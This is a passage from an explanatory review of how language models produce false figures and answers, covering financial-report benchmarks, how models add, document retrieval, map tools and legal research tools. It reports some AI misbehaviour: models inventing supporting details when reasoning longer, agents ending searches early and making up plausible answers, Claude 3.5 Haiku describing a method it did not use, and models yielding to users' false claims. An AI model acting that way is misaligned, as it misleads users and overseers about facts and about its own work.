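Zhang and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls as calculations get more complex. The main set supports this only weakly, because Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B all did better on two-variable calculations than on lookups, and the steep drop in the last column is based on only ten figures. A pilot set of 300 figures, which financial experts sorted by hand, fits the conclusion better. In that set, Qwen3-32B restored 80.7% of lookups but only 34.5% of comparisons, and GPT-4.1 went from 93.9% on lookups to 72.7% on two-variable calculations.

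Scale errors may explain why lookups were no easier in the main set. In a scale error, the model finds the right number but gives the wrong magnitude, such as "$150" for "$150 million". Growth rates and margins are usually percentages, which have no "million" to leave out. Correcting scale errors alone would raise Llama 3.3-70B from 37.0% to 57.7%.

The three-model filter may also have made the test easier. In the pilot, all three models agreed on 276 of the 300 figures that the experts considered answerable, so the filter would have discarded the other 24, which were presumably among the harder ones. It would also have let through 11 figures that the experts considered unanswerable, about 4% of those it kept, so some of the best models' errors may be faults in the test. The three models that chose the questions took the top three places, but this may not be favouritism, since they came first,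 second and fourth on the pilot figures.

Hidden figures can be hard to recover when the calculation takes several steps. In one case, the hidden figure was the amount a property fund paid for 90% of a venture that bought a shopping centre, Mohawk Commons, for $62.1 million. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 both took 90% of the price and answered $55.9 million. But the venture had a mortgage of about $39.8 million, which can be calculated from a table that put an 18.1% share of it at $7.2 million. Subtracting the mortgage from the price leaves $22.3 million, so the fund's 90% cost $20.1 million.

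The report's own figure was $20.2 million. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro restored it, and it happened to reach it through a small rounding error that put the mortgage at $39.7 million. The table's entries are also rounded and fit any answer from about $19.7 million to $20.5 million, so the figure was barely answerable at the precision FAITH required.

### How models add

Arithmetic can also produce false figures, partly because of how software splits numbers into tokens. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models and early Llama models give every digit its own token, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a token for every number of up to three digits. *IGC* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B splits longer numbers into groups of three digits, starting from the left. Cedar's revenue of 1310 becomes "131" and "0", while Alder's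 455 stays whole. To add the two figures, the model has to work out from the length of each number that "131" counts tens and "455" counts ones.

Adding commas to numbers can correct how their digits are grouped, because "1,310" splits into "1" and "310". In *Tokenization counts* (2024), adding commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on additions from 75.6% to 97.8%, and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. The digits were the same, so the grouping must account for most of the difference.

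Later models still make such mistakes on long numbers. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models from 2025 to add pairs of random numbers and write just the answer, with 100 pairs at each length from 1 to 100 digits. All the models that worked without code got worse as the numbers grew, and most got a noticeable share of the sums wrong by 20 digits. Figures in company accounts are usually shorter than that, so these error rates don't apply directly, but the kinds of error are informative.

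Misalignments and close carry errors account for 62.9% of GPT-5's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In a misalignment, the model shifts one number a few places before adding. GPT-5, which reads digits in threes, was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. In a close carry error, the model carries a one when a column adds up to 9, or fails to when it adds up to 10. For example, Birch's revenue for the two years is 388 + 371 = 759. The last column adds up to 9, so a model that wrongly carries a one from it gets 769.

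Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, looked for the source of these carry errors inside Qwen3-4B, using 10,000 additions of three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model holds a continuous estimate of how close each column is to receiving a carry:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits one column to the right, r₂ is the sum two columns to the right, and so on. The correct carry is the whole-number part of Φ. For the tens column of 388 + 371, Φ is 9/10 = 0.9, so the carry is 0. For the hundreds column it is 15/10 + 9/100 = 1.59, so the carry is 1. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model's estimate is Φ plus random noise. An error of just over 0.1 would then cause a false carry into the tens column, but a wrong carry into the hundreds column would take a larger error.

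They also trained small classifiers on Qwen's internal state. These could often recover the correct digit even when Qwen had written the wrong one, so the internal state contained information that Qwen failed to use.

This explanation does not extend to multiplication. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave small models 16,991 multiplication problems. In the Qwen models, wrong digits near the right-hand end usually had the correct parity (odd or even), whereas an off-by-one carry would flip it. Financial ratios need division, which may go wrong in other ways.

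For small numbers, models seem to combine many rough rules rather than calculate column by column. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) found this in four models, including Llama 3-8B, on arithmetic problems whose numbers each fit in one token. Each rule is stored in a few neurons. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it makes every answer in that range more likely. Others respond to different patterns, such as an even first number. No single rule identifies 158, but together they make it the most likely answer.

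To test this, Nikankin and colleagues switched off the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on sums that fitted the rule, and by less on other sums. The rules supported the correct answer slightly less on sums that Llama got wrong than on sums it got right, though the wrong ones didn't involve fewer rules. Models that read one digit at a time may work differently.

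Researchers who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 in 2025 found one internal pathway that estimates the total at roughly 92 and another that computes the final digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together these produce 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1. A model's explanation of a calculation it has already done is therefore weak evidence of the method it used.

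### A growth rate, step by step

Cedar's revenue rose from €1,240 million in 2023 to €1,310 million in 2024, an increase of 5.6%. A model can make a mistake at each step of this calculation.

1. **Find both figures.** Many reports print the latest year first. A model that assumes the opposite order swaps the years and reports a fall of 5.3%.
2. **Put them in the same unit.** If the text says "€1.31 billion" and the table says 1,240, in millions, a model that ignores the units calculates a fall of 99.9%. If it drops "million" from both figures, the growth rate is still right because the units cancel. The increase in money is then wrong by a factor of a million, at €70 instead of €70 million.
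3. **Subtract, then divide by the earlier year.** 70 / 1,240 = 0.05645. Dividing by the later year gives 5.3%.
4. **Round at the end.** The answer is 5.6%. A model that first rounds the figures to €1.2 billion and €1.3 billion gets 8.3%.

Running code removes most of the arithmetic errors. The model writes a line such as `round((1310 - 1240) / 1240 * 100, 1)`, and an interpreter returns 5.6. Bie and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without code, and of all the systems they tested, only the version with code stayed close to 100% accuracy on long numbers. Its few errors occurred when it didn't use the tool or miscopied the result.

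But a program, like a database query, can give an exact answer to the wrong question. A program that divides by 1,310 also runs without error and returns 5.3. In the Mohawk Commons case, the mistake was leaving out the mortgage. Checking the arithmetic with a calculator would not have revealed it, because 90% of $62.1 million is $55.9 million.

Writing code can even lower accuracy when a table contains a lot of prose. *RUST-BENCH* (Abhyankar, Chaurasia and colleagues, 2025) tested models on long tables of research grants and basketball games, in which some columns held whole paragraphs. On the grants, GPT-4o-mini answered 44.4% of questions correctly when it reasoned in words, 36.6% when it answered directly, and 32.8% when it wrote a program. Writing a program was the least accurate of the four prompting methods for every model. Abhyankar and colleagues think the likely reason is the mixture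 of fields and free text. Annual reports also mix tables with text, though mostly side by side rather than in the same cells.

Newer models still fall short. In the spreadsheet tests by Garre and colleagues, even the best agent failed most of its attempts, although it could use software.

### Finding the right page

FAITH supplies the right tables, but an analyst with thousands of reports has to find them first. In *T²-RAGBench*, Strich, Isgorur and colleagues (2025) measured how much this search reduces accuracy. They combined three existing sets of financial questions into 23,088 questions about 7,318 documents, each roughly a page of text and tables.

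The original questions were written for a reader who already had the page. The answer to "What was revenue in 2019?" depends on the company, so Strich and colleagues had a model rewrite each question to include details such as the company's name and the year of the report. In a sample that experts checked, the share of questions with a single correct answer rose from 11.8% to 93%.

Llama 3.3-70B then answered the questions under several conditions. When it used retrieval, it received the top three pages.

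| What the model received | Correct page included | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | – | 5.1% |
| Pages from an embedding search | 39.8% | 35.8% |
| Pages from a combined keyword and embedding search | 49.4% | 40.9% |
| The correct page | 100% | 72.7% |

A second model, QwQ-32B, scored within about a point of Llama in each case. The low score without documents shows that the models had not memorised the answers. Neither model ran code, so retrieval alone accounts for the rise from 5.1% to 40.9%. The remaining 32-point gap to the last row is mostly due to failures to retrieve the right page.

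Even when given the correct page, Llama got more than a quarter of the questions wrong. Strich and colleagues examined 1,583 such errors and attributed most to arithmetic mistakes, parsing errors or unnecessary reasoning. About 11% came from faults in the questions.

The scoring is also lenient, because it ignores plus and minus signs and powers of ten. "€70" counts as correct when the answer is €70 million, and a 5.6% fall counts as a 5.6% rise. This scoring would therefore miss the scale errors that lowered Llama 3.3-70B's score in FAITH by about 20 points.

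Annual reports are hard for an embedding search to tell apart because they can share layout and figures as well as wording. Birch's reports for 2023 and 2024 have the same headings and row labels, and each prints the previous year's figures for comparison, so the 2023 revenue of €388 million appears in both. Alder's report has the same rows with different numbers. Each embedding represents a whole page of about 900 tokens, only a few of which give the company's name and the year, so pages for different years or firms can have nearly the same embedding.

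If the search returns Alder's page and the model gives Alder's revenue as Birch's, the result is an extrinsic hallucination, even though the model copied the number correctly. The model can also answer correctly without the correct page if another page repeats the figure. If Llama were right 72.7% of the time whenever it had the correct page, that would account for about 36 of its 40.9 points under combined search. Some of the rest may come from these other pages.

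Akarsu, Karaman and Mierbach (2026), in *From BM25 to Corrective RAG*, compared ten retrieval methods on the same benchmark. They did not test near-identical pages separately, but several of their results fit this explanation. The table shows how often the correct page was among the first five:

| Method | Correct page in the top five |
|---|---|
| Embedding search, with an invented answer as the query | 54.4% |
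| Embedding search | 58.7% |
| Embedding search, with a summary added to each page | 61.5% |
| Keyword search | 64.4% |
| Keyword and embedding search combined | 69.5% |
| Combined search, then reranking | 81.6% |

Keyword search, which scores a page by the words it shares with the question, beat one of the strongest commercial embedding models. Akarsu and colleagues attribute this to exact terms such as company names and financial periods. Adding a short summary with the company, period and main measures to each page also helped. The worst method had a model write a hypothetical answer and searched for pages similar to it. The model hallucinated plausible figures, which drew the search away from the right page.

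Reranking helped most. A second model processed the question together with each of the top 50 pages, which let it compare names and years directly, and then reordered the pages. The choice of reranker matters, however, because an older, smaller one lowered Llama's accuracy from 35.8% to 30.5% in the tests by Strich and colleagues.

Akarsu and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 sort 100 failed searches by cause. It attributed 73 to table structure, where the question states a row label and a year together but the table puts them in separate cells, so the two don't match. The five categories did not include "wrong year" or "wrong company", so the analysis doesn't measure how often near-identical pages caused the failure.

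GPT-5.4 got 34.6% of questions right with the combined search and 40.3% with the correct page. This gap of about six points is much smaller than Llama's, but it doesn't mean that retrieval is nearly solved. Even with the correct page, GPT-5.4 scored far below the 72.7% of a much older model, likely because it was prompted to give just the number. Without written working, it probably failed many calculations whether or not it had the right page.

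The same prompt told the model to reply "UNANSWERABLE" if the pages did not contain the answer. Akarsu and colleagues report only the share of correct numbers, so their scores don't distinguish GPT-5.4's false figures from its abstentions.

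## Street maps: answering from memory and from a spatial database

Finding the nearest pharmacy requires knowing the position of every pharmacy in town and comparing their distances. An embedding search is little help here because it finds pages with similar wording. Spatial databases store positions and compute distances exactly, so street maps allow a clear comparison between answering from a model's memory and grounding answers in a tool.

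Choudhary, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LimoBench*, made this comparison with 82 questions about West Lafayette, Indiana. They took the questions and the correct answers from one copy of OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers maintain. It lists 494 places, such as shops and schools, in 35.7 km². Seventy of the questions use names and categories that the map contains, with ten questions for each of seven operations:

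| Operation | Example | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Geocoding | What are the coordinates of Universal Fitness? | Within 50 metres |
| Reverse geocoding | What is at latitude 40.423297, longitude −86.901085? | Right place or address |
| Direction | Which way is one named place from another? | Right one of eight compass points |
| Route | How far is it by bike between two places? | Within 1% or one metre |
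| Range search | Which pharmacies lie inside this rectangle? | F1 |
| Nearest neighbours | Which five supermarkets are closest to a school? | F1 |
| Spatial join | Which car repair shops and pubs are within 200 metres of each other? | F1 |

F1 here compares the model's list of places with the correct list. The other twelve questions need some interpretation. One, for example, refers to "PMU", a building that OpenStreetMap calls Purdue Student Union. Choudhary and colleagues ran each set of questions three times in every configuration.

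### What models know about places

Without tools, OpenAI's small model GPT-6 Luna scored 3.1% on the seventy plainly worded questions. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12.0%. Compass directions accounted for 2.9 of Luna's 3.1 points. Luna was right on 20% of them, while random guesses among eight directions would be right 12.5% of the time.

These scores don't give a hallucination rate, because missing and false answers both scored zero. But Choudhary and colleagues report that models often gave plausible answers from the right region, which a user could easily mistake for correct ones. In a preliminary test in four cities, two models misplaced locations by hundreds of metres to several kilometres. The errors were generally larger in West Lafayette and Indianapolis than in Chicago and New York, probably because the training data contains less text about the smaller cities.

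Models identify the country at a set of coordinates much more reliably than the city. *GPSBench* (Truong, Lau and Qi, 2026) asked 14 models to name the city at given coordinates. Depending on the model, 59–97% of answers named the right country, 26–73% the right state or province, and only 1–23% the right city. Wrong answers often named a famous city in the right country.

Calculating with coordinates is a separate skill from recalling them. When Truong and colleagues supplied the coordinates of two points, GPT-5.1's distances were off by 0.1% on average. In a small set of direction questions, models placed Toronto north of Portland, Oregon, apparently because Canada is north of the United States. They answered correctly when the prompt gave both latitudes, 45.5° for Portland and 43.7° for Toronto. So a strong model can do some of the geometry if it has the positions. Finding a route also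 requires the street network, which can't be calculated from coordinates.

Coordinates may be harder to learn because of how they are written as text. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that coordinate tokens do not directly encode how close two places are. For instance, latitudes 40.4299 and 40.4300 are about 11 metres apart, but their last three digits all differ.

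### Why more reasoning did not help

Users can set how much a model reasons before it answers. Raising GPT-6 Luna's setting from low to high increased its score from 3.1% to 4.3%. The average time per question rose from 6.2 to 28.5 seconds, and the cost nearly quadrupled.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) offers an explanation from information theory. A model without tools has only its prompt and its weights to work with. If the answer is an arbitrary fact, like a birthday, and the weights contain no information about it, further reasoning cannot supply it. A gym's coordinates are also an arbitrary fact.

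Zhao and colleagues tested 14 reasoning models and found that longer reasoning didn't consistently improve accuracy and often led to more false answers. When they raised the reasoning setting of gpt-oss-20b, 95% of its new false answers on SimpleQA were to questions it had previously declined to answer. In one case, the model started with a tentative date, made up supporting details, and then stated the date with confidence.

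There is also evidence that reasoning improves recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that reasoning raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare facts by 20.1 percentage points, and that leading models can reach 10–20% of facts only by reasoning. This is compatible with the LimoBench result because the paper concerns facts already stored in the weights and compares reasoning with direct answers, whereas GPT-6 Luna did some reasoning even on the low setting. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that switching reasoning on can help, and that the benefit levels off as the model reasons for longer.

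### Training a model on local facts

If a model's weights lack a fact, developers can try to add it by further training. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models*, after building GeoHaluBench, a benchmark that distinguishes five types of error: inventing a place, overlooking a real place, inventing a relation between places, overlooking a real relation, and misstating an attribute of a place, such as its category or area.

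The questions are multiple choice. In one, the model must choose which of these is in Beijing: Silver Spoon Cafe, Haidian Library or neither. The café is fictional, so choosing it counts as inventing a place. Choosing "neither" counts as overlooking the library. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest of the 19 models on the Beijing questions, with 50.3%. Random guessing would score 35.5%, and two models did worse than that.

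Wang and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge causes more of the errors than invention does, because models overlooked real places and relations more often than expected. But a model that has no information about Haidian Library might choose "neither" as the closest option to "I don't know". The scores seem to depend on how models choose between options as well as on what they know. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 42.9%, slightly more than the 41.3% of Llama 3.1 405B, which has about 800 times as many parameters. When Wang and colleagues added the option "Cannot Determine", models that often chose it tended to fall in the rankings, because abstentions don't count as correct.

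For the training, they gave Llama-3.1-8B thousands of statements about places, each labelled factual or hallucinated. They adapted a method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes factual answers more likely and hallucinated ones less likely. Apart from constant weights, it assigns each answer y to a prompt x this value, which training tries to increase:

r = log( p_new(y|x) / p_old(y|x) )

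value = σ( β · (r − z₀) ) if y is factual, or σ( β · (z₀ − r) ) if y is hallucinated

Here r measures how much more likely the answer has become since training began, z₀ is the model's average drift from its original version, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. A larger β makes the value level off after a smaller change in r, which keeps the model closer to the original. Standard KTO uses a single β, but Wang and colleagues used 0.1 for the existence of places, 0.3 for relations and 0.5 for attributes, and called the result DynamicKTO.

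On the version of the test with "Cannot Determine", the model's accuracy rose from 35.1% to 48.6%. The best result with a single β was 37.5%. The "29.6%" improvement in the paper's abstract is the relative gain from 37.5% to 48.6%, a difference of 11 percentage points.

Even after training, the model gave the right answer less than half the time. The training statements and test questions had no identical items but came from the same knowledge graph, so the gain may not carry over to places outside it. Training also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 69.2% to 63.8%.

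### One question, two tool calls

Choudhary and colleagues instead left the weights alone and gave models a set of 12 tools called Limo. The tools run on a spatial database, a place-name search engine and a route planner. To find the five supermarkets nearest to the Montessori School of Greater Lafayette, a model would go through three steps:

1. It calls `geocode` with the school's name. The tool returns the matching places, best match first, each with an identifier.
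2. It calls `knn_search` with the school's identifier, the number 5 and the filter `shop=supermarket`, which is OpenStreetMap's tag for that category.
3. The database computes the distances and returns the five nearest supermarkets in order. The model copies them into its answer.

The model has to understand the question, pick the right school and choose the right tag, but it does no geometry. With these tools, GPT-6 Luna's score rose from 3.1% to 99.3%. It got every question right in four of the seven operations and scored lowest on spatial joins, at 97.2%.

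Luna processed 7.7 times as many tokens per question with the tools, because each step adds tool descriptions and results to the prompt. Each question cost only 2.2 times as much, about 0.04 US cents, and the average time rose from 6.18 to 6.36 seconds. Answering with tools was cheaper and more than four times as fast as answering from memory with high reasoning effort. The databases ran on the researchers' own computer, so a remote map service would probably be slower.

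In a comparison of models from several companies, scores with Limo ranged from 92.2% to 100%. Choudhary and colleagues separately tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which scored only 73.6% and made more than one failed tool call for every two questions.

The remaining errors came mostly from choosing the wrong inputs. In two of three runs on one spatial join, GPT-6 Luna searched place names for a category instead of using the category's tag. A search for "pub" could miss a pub called the Red Lion and include a public library. The model would then output the resulting list as fact.

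On the twelve questions that need interpretation, Luna scored 95.8% with low reasoning effort and 100% with high effort. It made three errors in 108 attempts across three effort settings. Two of the errors were on direction questions, where it picked the wrong Starbucks next to a Chipotle. More reasoning may help because the model can look up each candidate before it chooses, but with so few errors the difference could be due to chance.

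### Why the choice of tools mattered

Access to map data was not enough by itself. Choudhary and colleagues also gave GPT-6 Luna two other toolsets, both using the same map of West Lafayette:

| Toolset | Accuracy | Tool calls per question | Tokens per question | Operations with no dedicated tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limo | 99.3% | 2.66 | 19,200 | None |
| a-tsitanov | 75.8% | 4.10 | 46,900 | Routes, directions, spatial joins |
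| NERV | 50.8% | 5.32 | 32,200 | Directions, nearest neighbours, spatial joins |

When a tool was missing, the model had to combine several simpler calls. It scored zero on routes with the a-tsitanov toolset and on spatial joins with NERV. The a-tsitanov toolset accepts database queries, which can fill some gaps, but the model then has to learn how the database is organised and write the spatial query itself.

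Limo's design also makes some errors easier to notice. Its search tools accept an identifier or coordinates but not a name, so the model has to look up the place first. If that lookup fails, the tool reports the failure. A tool that looked up the name on its own might search around the wrong place and return a plausible list.

The comparison favours Limo, however, because the same researchers designed Limo and the benchmark, and Limo has a tool for every operation in the benchmark. NERV also plans routes with a different engine from the one that produced the correct answers, so a reasonable route could fall outside the 1% margin. Removing one tool at a time from Limo would show more clearly how much each tool contributes.

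Other evidence suggests that a model can do worse with a poor tool setup than with no tools. *Trust Before Autonomy* (2026), a review of AI agents for mapping and satellite imagery, compares GPT-4o-mini's scores on MapEval-API, a set of multiple-choice map questions: 32.2% without tools, 23.0% with one tool-using setup and 45.2% with another.

Longer tasks are also much harder than LimoBench's questions. *GISAgentBench* (2026) tested six agents on 349 tasks adapted from professional map analysts' forum questions. The agents were given 128 mapping functions, and the best one completed 32.7% of the tasks. Most failures came from agents leaving out steps or doing them in the wrong order. Few came from badly formed function calls.

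### Stopping the search too early

Limo's tools can search all of West Lafayette in one call. *EVGeoQA* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that could search only part of a city at a time. A user in Hangzhou, Qingdao or Linyi, in China, wants to charge an electric car and do something else nearby, such as get a coffee. The agent has to find a charging station within a kilometre of a suitable place.

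The agent has four tools. One lists charging stations within 5 km of a point, another lists places within 1 km, a third moves the search point, and the fourth calculates driving distance. If no nearby station is suitable, the agent has to move the search point and look again. It can make up to 20 tool calls. For each question, up to five of the closest suitable stations count as correct.

The models did worse when the best station was farther away. In Hangzhou, their average score on Hits@2, which checks for a correct station among the first two suggestions, was 52.5% when the best station was within 10 km and 35.3% over all distances. The 35.3% includes the nearby cases, so the score for stations beyond 10 km must have been lower.

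Wu and colleagues attribute much of the decline to agents that stopped exploring early and made up a plausible answer from what they had already found. In Linyi, the agents moved the search point fewer than four times per question on average, even with no limit on distance. Nothing checked whether they had searched far enough, whereas a simulator can reject a robot's impossible movement.

Some agents found all the necessary data but still answered wrongly because they mixed up the attributes of different places. An agent might, for example, attach one station's café to another. These are intrinsic hallucinations, like the misread table cells, except that the data came from the agent's own tool calls.

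Reasoning before answering helped more here than in LimoBench. In Hangzhou, it raised Qwen3-8B's Hits@2 over all distances from 28.9% to 34.5%. In Linyi, the model moved the search point about twice as often with reasoning as without it. Reasoning can therefore help when it leads the model to fetch more data. But the effect was inconsistent, and in Qingdao the model's score fell from 27.7% to 24.2% with reasoning.

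Wu and colleagues set the 5 km limit to test exploration. A tool that matched stations with nearby cafés across the whole city would remove most of the need to explore. The newest models in the test date from 2025, and later agents may search more thoroughly. *MapSatisfyBench* (2026) reports that current map agents generally complete explicit requests and keep to the facts, but are worse at meeting needs that users leave unstated.

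### What a score of 99.3% measures

In LimoBench, the correct answers come from the same map data, place-name search and route planner as Limo's answers. A perfect score therefore shows that a model used the tools correctly, but not that the map is right. If a pharmacy has closed and OpenStreetMap still lists it, the tools and the answer key will both include it. *Toward Governance-Aware Autonomous GIS* (2026), a review of risks in AI mapping, describes a hypothetical case in which an outdated map sends emergency supplies along roads that no longer exist.

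The benchmark covers one city with ten questions per operation, and Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show how well the results generalise. They also kept only questions that the database could answer, so the scores don't measure whether a model abstains when a place doesn't exist.

LimoBench doesn't test passage retrieval either. Perez (2026), in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, tested a method closer to it, in which a program collected map and population data for the area within walking distance of a point, calculated summary figures and put them in the prompt. Perez tested 16 configurations of open models on one location each in Chicago, Paris and Hanoi, with ten runs per location. Each conversation had two ordinary questions, then a third containing a false claim that contradicted the data.

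The Chicago data listed no supermarket, but in the third question the user praised the area for having supermarkets within easy walking distance. Llama-3.1-8B accepted this claim in eight of ten runs, even though it had already said that the data showed none. Across the three cities, Gemma 3 12B scored 4 out of 30 for resisting false claims, while its successor, Gemma 4 12B, scored about 23. Reasoning before answering made responses 2.6 to 4.6 times slower and had no consistent effect on how well models resisted false claims.

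The models did worst in Hanoi, where the user claimed that hardly anyone lived in the area because it was mainly for shops and tourists. The data showed 7,131 residents in 0.18 km², the highest density of the three locations. The data also included a general warning that resident counts can be very low in commercial districts, and many models cited this as if it described the area. Across all models, the score for resisting the false claim was 14% of the maximum in Hanoi and 65% in Chicago.

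## Legal and medical records: what document retrieval fixes and what it leaves

A spatial database can compute the nearest pharmacy, but not what a court decided or how a patient's illness developed, because those answers are in prose spread over thousands of court opinions or hundreds of clinical notes. Companies that sell AI tools to lawyers have therefore relied on retrieval. Early on, LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the rival service Westlaw, said that retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly zero".

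Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested these claims on three products. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research search court cases and statutes. Ask Practical Law AI, which like Westlaw is a Thomson Reuters product, searches only guides that the company's lawyers wrote. For comparison, Magesh and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-4 without retrieval. They ran the tests between March and May 2024, and both companies have since released newer products, so the error rates are out of date and the reasons for the errors are of more lasting interest.

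### The 2024 test of legal research tools

Magesh and colleagues registered their 202 questions publicly before the test, so they could not pick questions according to the results.

| Type of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | Should a court dismiss a wrongful-death suit against an airline? |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Must employers in one group of states accommodate a disability that makes commuting hard? |
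| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the opinion in a named case? |
| False premise | 22 | Which case shows that negligence by officials can violate due process? (It can't.) |

The study counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. For example, the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage, but a tool that cites *Miranda v. Arizona* for this is hallucinating, because that case is about police questioning. The LexisNexis slogan is true only under a much narrower definition of hallucination, in which a citation passes if its link opens a real document. An answer was accurate if it was true and properly cited, and incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave no source for its main claims.

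| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

*What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), an LLRX review for lawyers, reports that GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions. Westlaw's tool appears to run on GPT-4, so the gap between its 33% and GPT-4's 43% is the closest the test comes to isolating the effect of retrieval. The comparison is not clean, because Magesh and colleagues told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which would encourage guessing, and nobody outside Thomson Reuters knows what instructions the model gets in Westlaw's tool.

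Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated as rarely as Lexis+ AI, but mainly because it so often failed to give a complete answer. When incomplete answers are excluded, its hallucination rate rises to about 46%, compared with 44% for Westlaw and 21% for Lexis+ AI. On a similar measure, Magesh and colleagues found that neither Thomson Reuters product was significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4.

These rates probably overstate the risk in everyday use, because Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions. A single false statement also failed a whole answer, which put Westlaw at a disadvantage because its answers were longer, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI.

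### How a retrieved document leads to a false answer

The three tools list the documents they retrieve, so Magesh and colleagues could compare each answer with its sources and look for where it went wrong.

Some answers were wrong because the tool retrieved the wrong sources. When asked to define the "moral wrong doctrine", a rule about defendants who were mistaken about the facts, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about the similar-sounding but unrelated "moral turpitude". Ask Practical Law AI made a similar mistake on the airline question. The airline had filed a motion to dismiss, so the tool fetched guides to such motions in bankruptcy and patent law. The deciding issue was negligence, which a lawyer would have worked out before searching. A legal question may not name the issue that decides it, unlike a financial question, which names the company and year it concerns.

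The model can also misread a relevant document that the search finds. Westlaw's tool reported that in *Bragg v. Linden Research* the court recognised players' full intellectual property rights in things they made in the game Second Life, but the cited passage describes an announcement by the defendant, which ran the game. The tool also reported that in *Doo v. Packwood* a restriction on opening a grocery store was potentially unenforceable. The trial court had ruled that way, but the cited opinion reversed its ruling.

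Both errors come from the way judges write. An opinion usually recounts each side's arguments and the lower court's ruling before giving its own decision, so the meaning of a sentence depends on whose view it reports, much as the meaning of a number in a table depends on its heading. A program that cuts the opinion into passages can separate a claim from the text that identifies who made it. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described similar errors in the Westlaw and Lexis tools, which often cited real cases for principles they did not support. The defender discovered this only by reading the cases.

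A model may read a passage correctly and still be wrong about the law, because the passage no longer applies or never applied to the case at hand. When asked when police may search a car if the driver has no identification, Lexis+ AI gave the rule from the California case *Arturo D.* and cited *People v. Lopez* in support, but *Lopez* overruled *Arturo D.* A search based on similar wording is prone to this mistake, since a court that overturns a rule normally has to describe it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that evaluations should check whether a source exists and whether it supports the claim for the relevant place, date and court.

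Westlaw marks overruled cases with a red flag. Magesh and colleagues found that its AI tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled or reversed case without citing the case. They suspect that the software adds citations after the model has written its text and leaves out flagged cases. If so, this apparent safeguard makes the error harder to notice, because readers get the outdated rule without the citation that would have exposed it.

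Finally, the user's question may contain an error that the model accepts. In a trial before the main test, Ask Practical Law AI received a question that wrongly assumed Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had opposed the Supreme Court's decision on same-sex marriage. The tool did not correct this and added more false details. Such failures were rare in the main test, where the tools were most accurate on the false-premise questions. The scoring raised their accuracy on these questions, the only ones where a refusal counted as correct if it said the tool had found no relevant sources. Still, the legal tools did much better than most of the small open models in Perez's map test, which often accepted claims that contradicted their data.

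Magesh and colleagues estimated how often each cause contributed to a hallucination. Some answers had more than one cause.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Inapplicable or overruled authority | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error, including misreading | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| False premise accepted | 6% | 0% | 3% |

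These are shares of each tool's hallucinations, and Westlaw had about twice as many as Lexis+ AI. Poor retrieval contributed to a hallucination on about 8% of all questions for Lexis+ AI and 7% for Westlaw, while reasoning errors contributed on about 5% for Lexis+ AI and 20% for Westlaw. By this estimate, retrieval failed about equally often in both tools, and the difference in their hallucination rates came almost entirely from reasoning errors. The estimate is rough because the tools do not show which passages the model received, but it suggests that a better search engine would have prevented only a small part of Westlaw's hallucinations.

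### Newer tests of legal tools

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the newer tests, but its 1,647 yes-or-no questions cover only unemployment insurance in the 50 US states. The correct answers came from a comparison of state laws that government lawyers spend more than six months compiling each year. The commercial products tested were newer ones that Westlaw and LexisNexis sell specifically for comparing states.

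| System | Accuracy | "Yes" answers that were right | True "yes" cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| Standard RAG, from an earlier study | 66% | 57% | 81% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |

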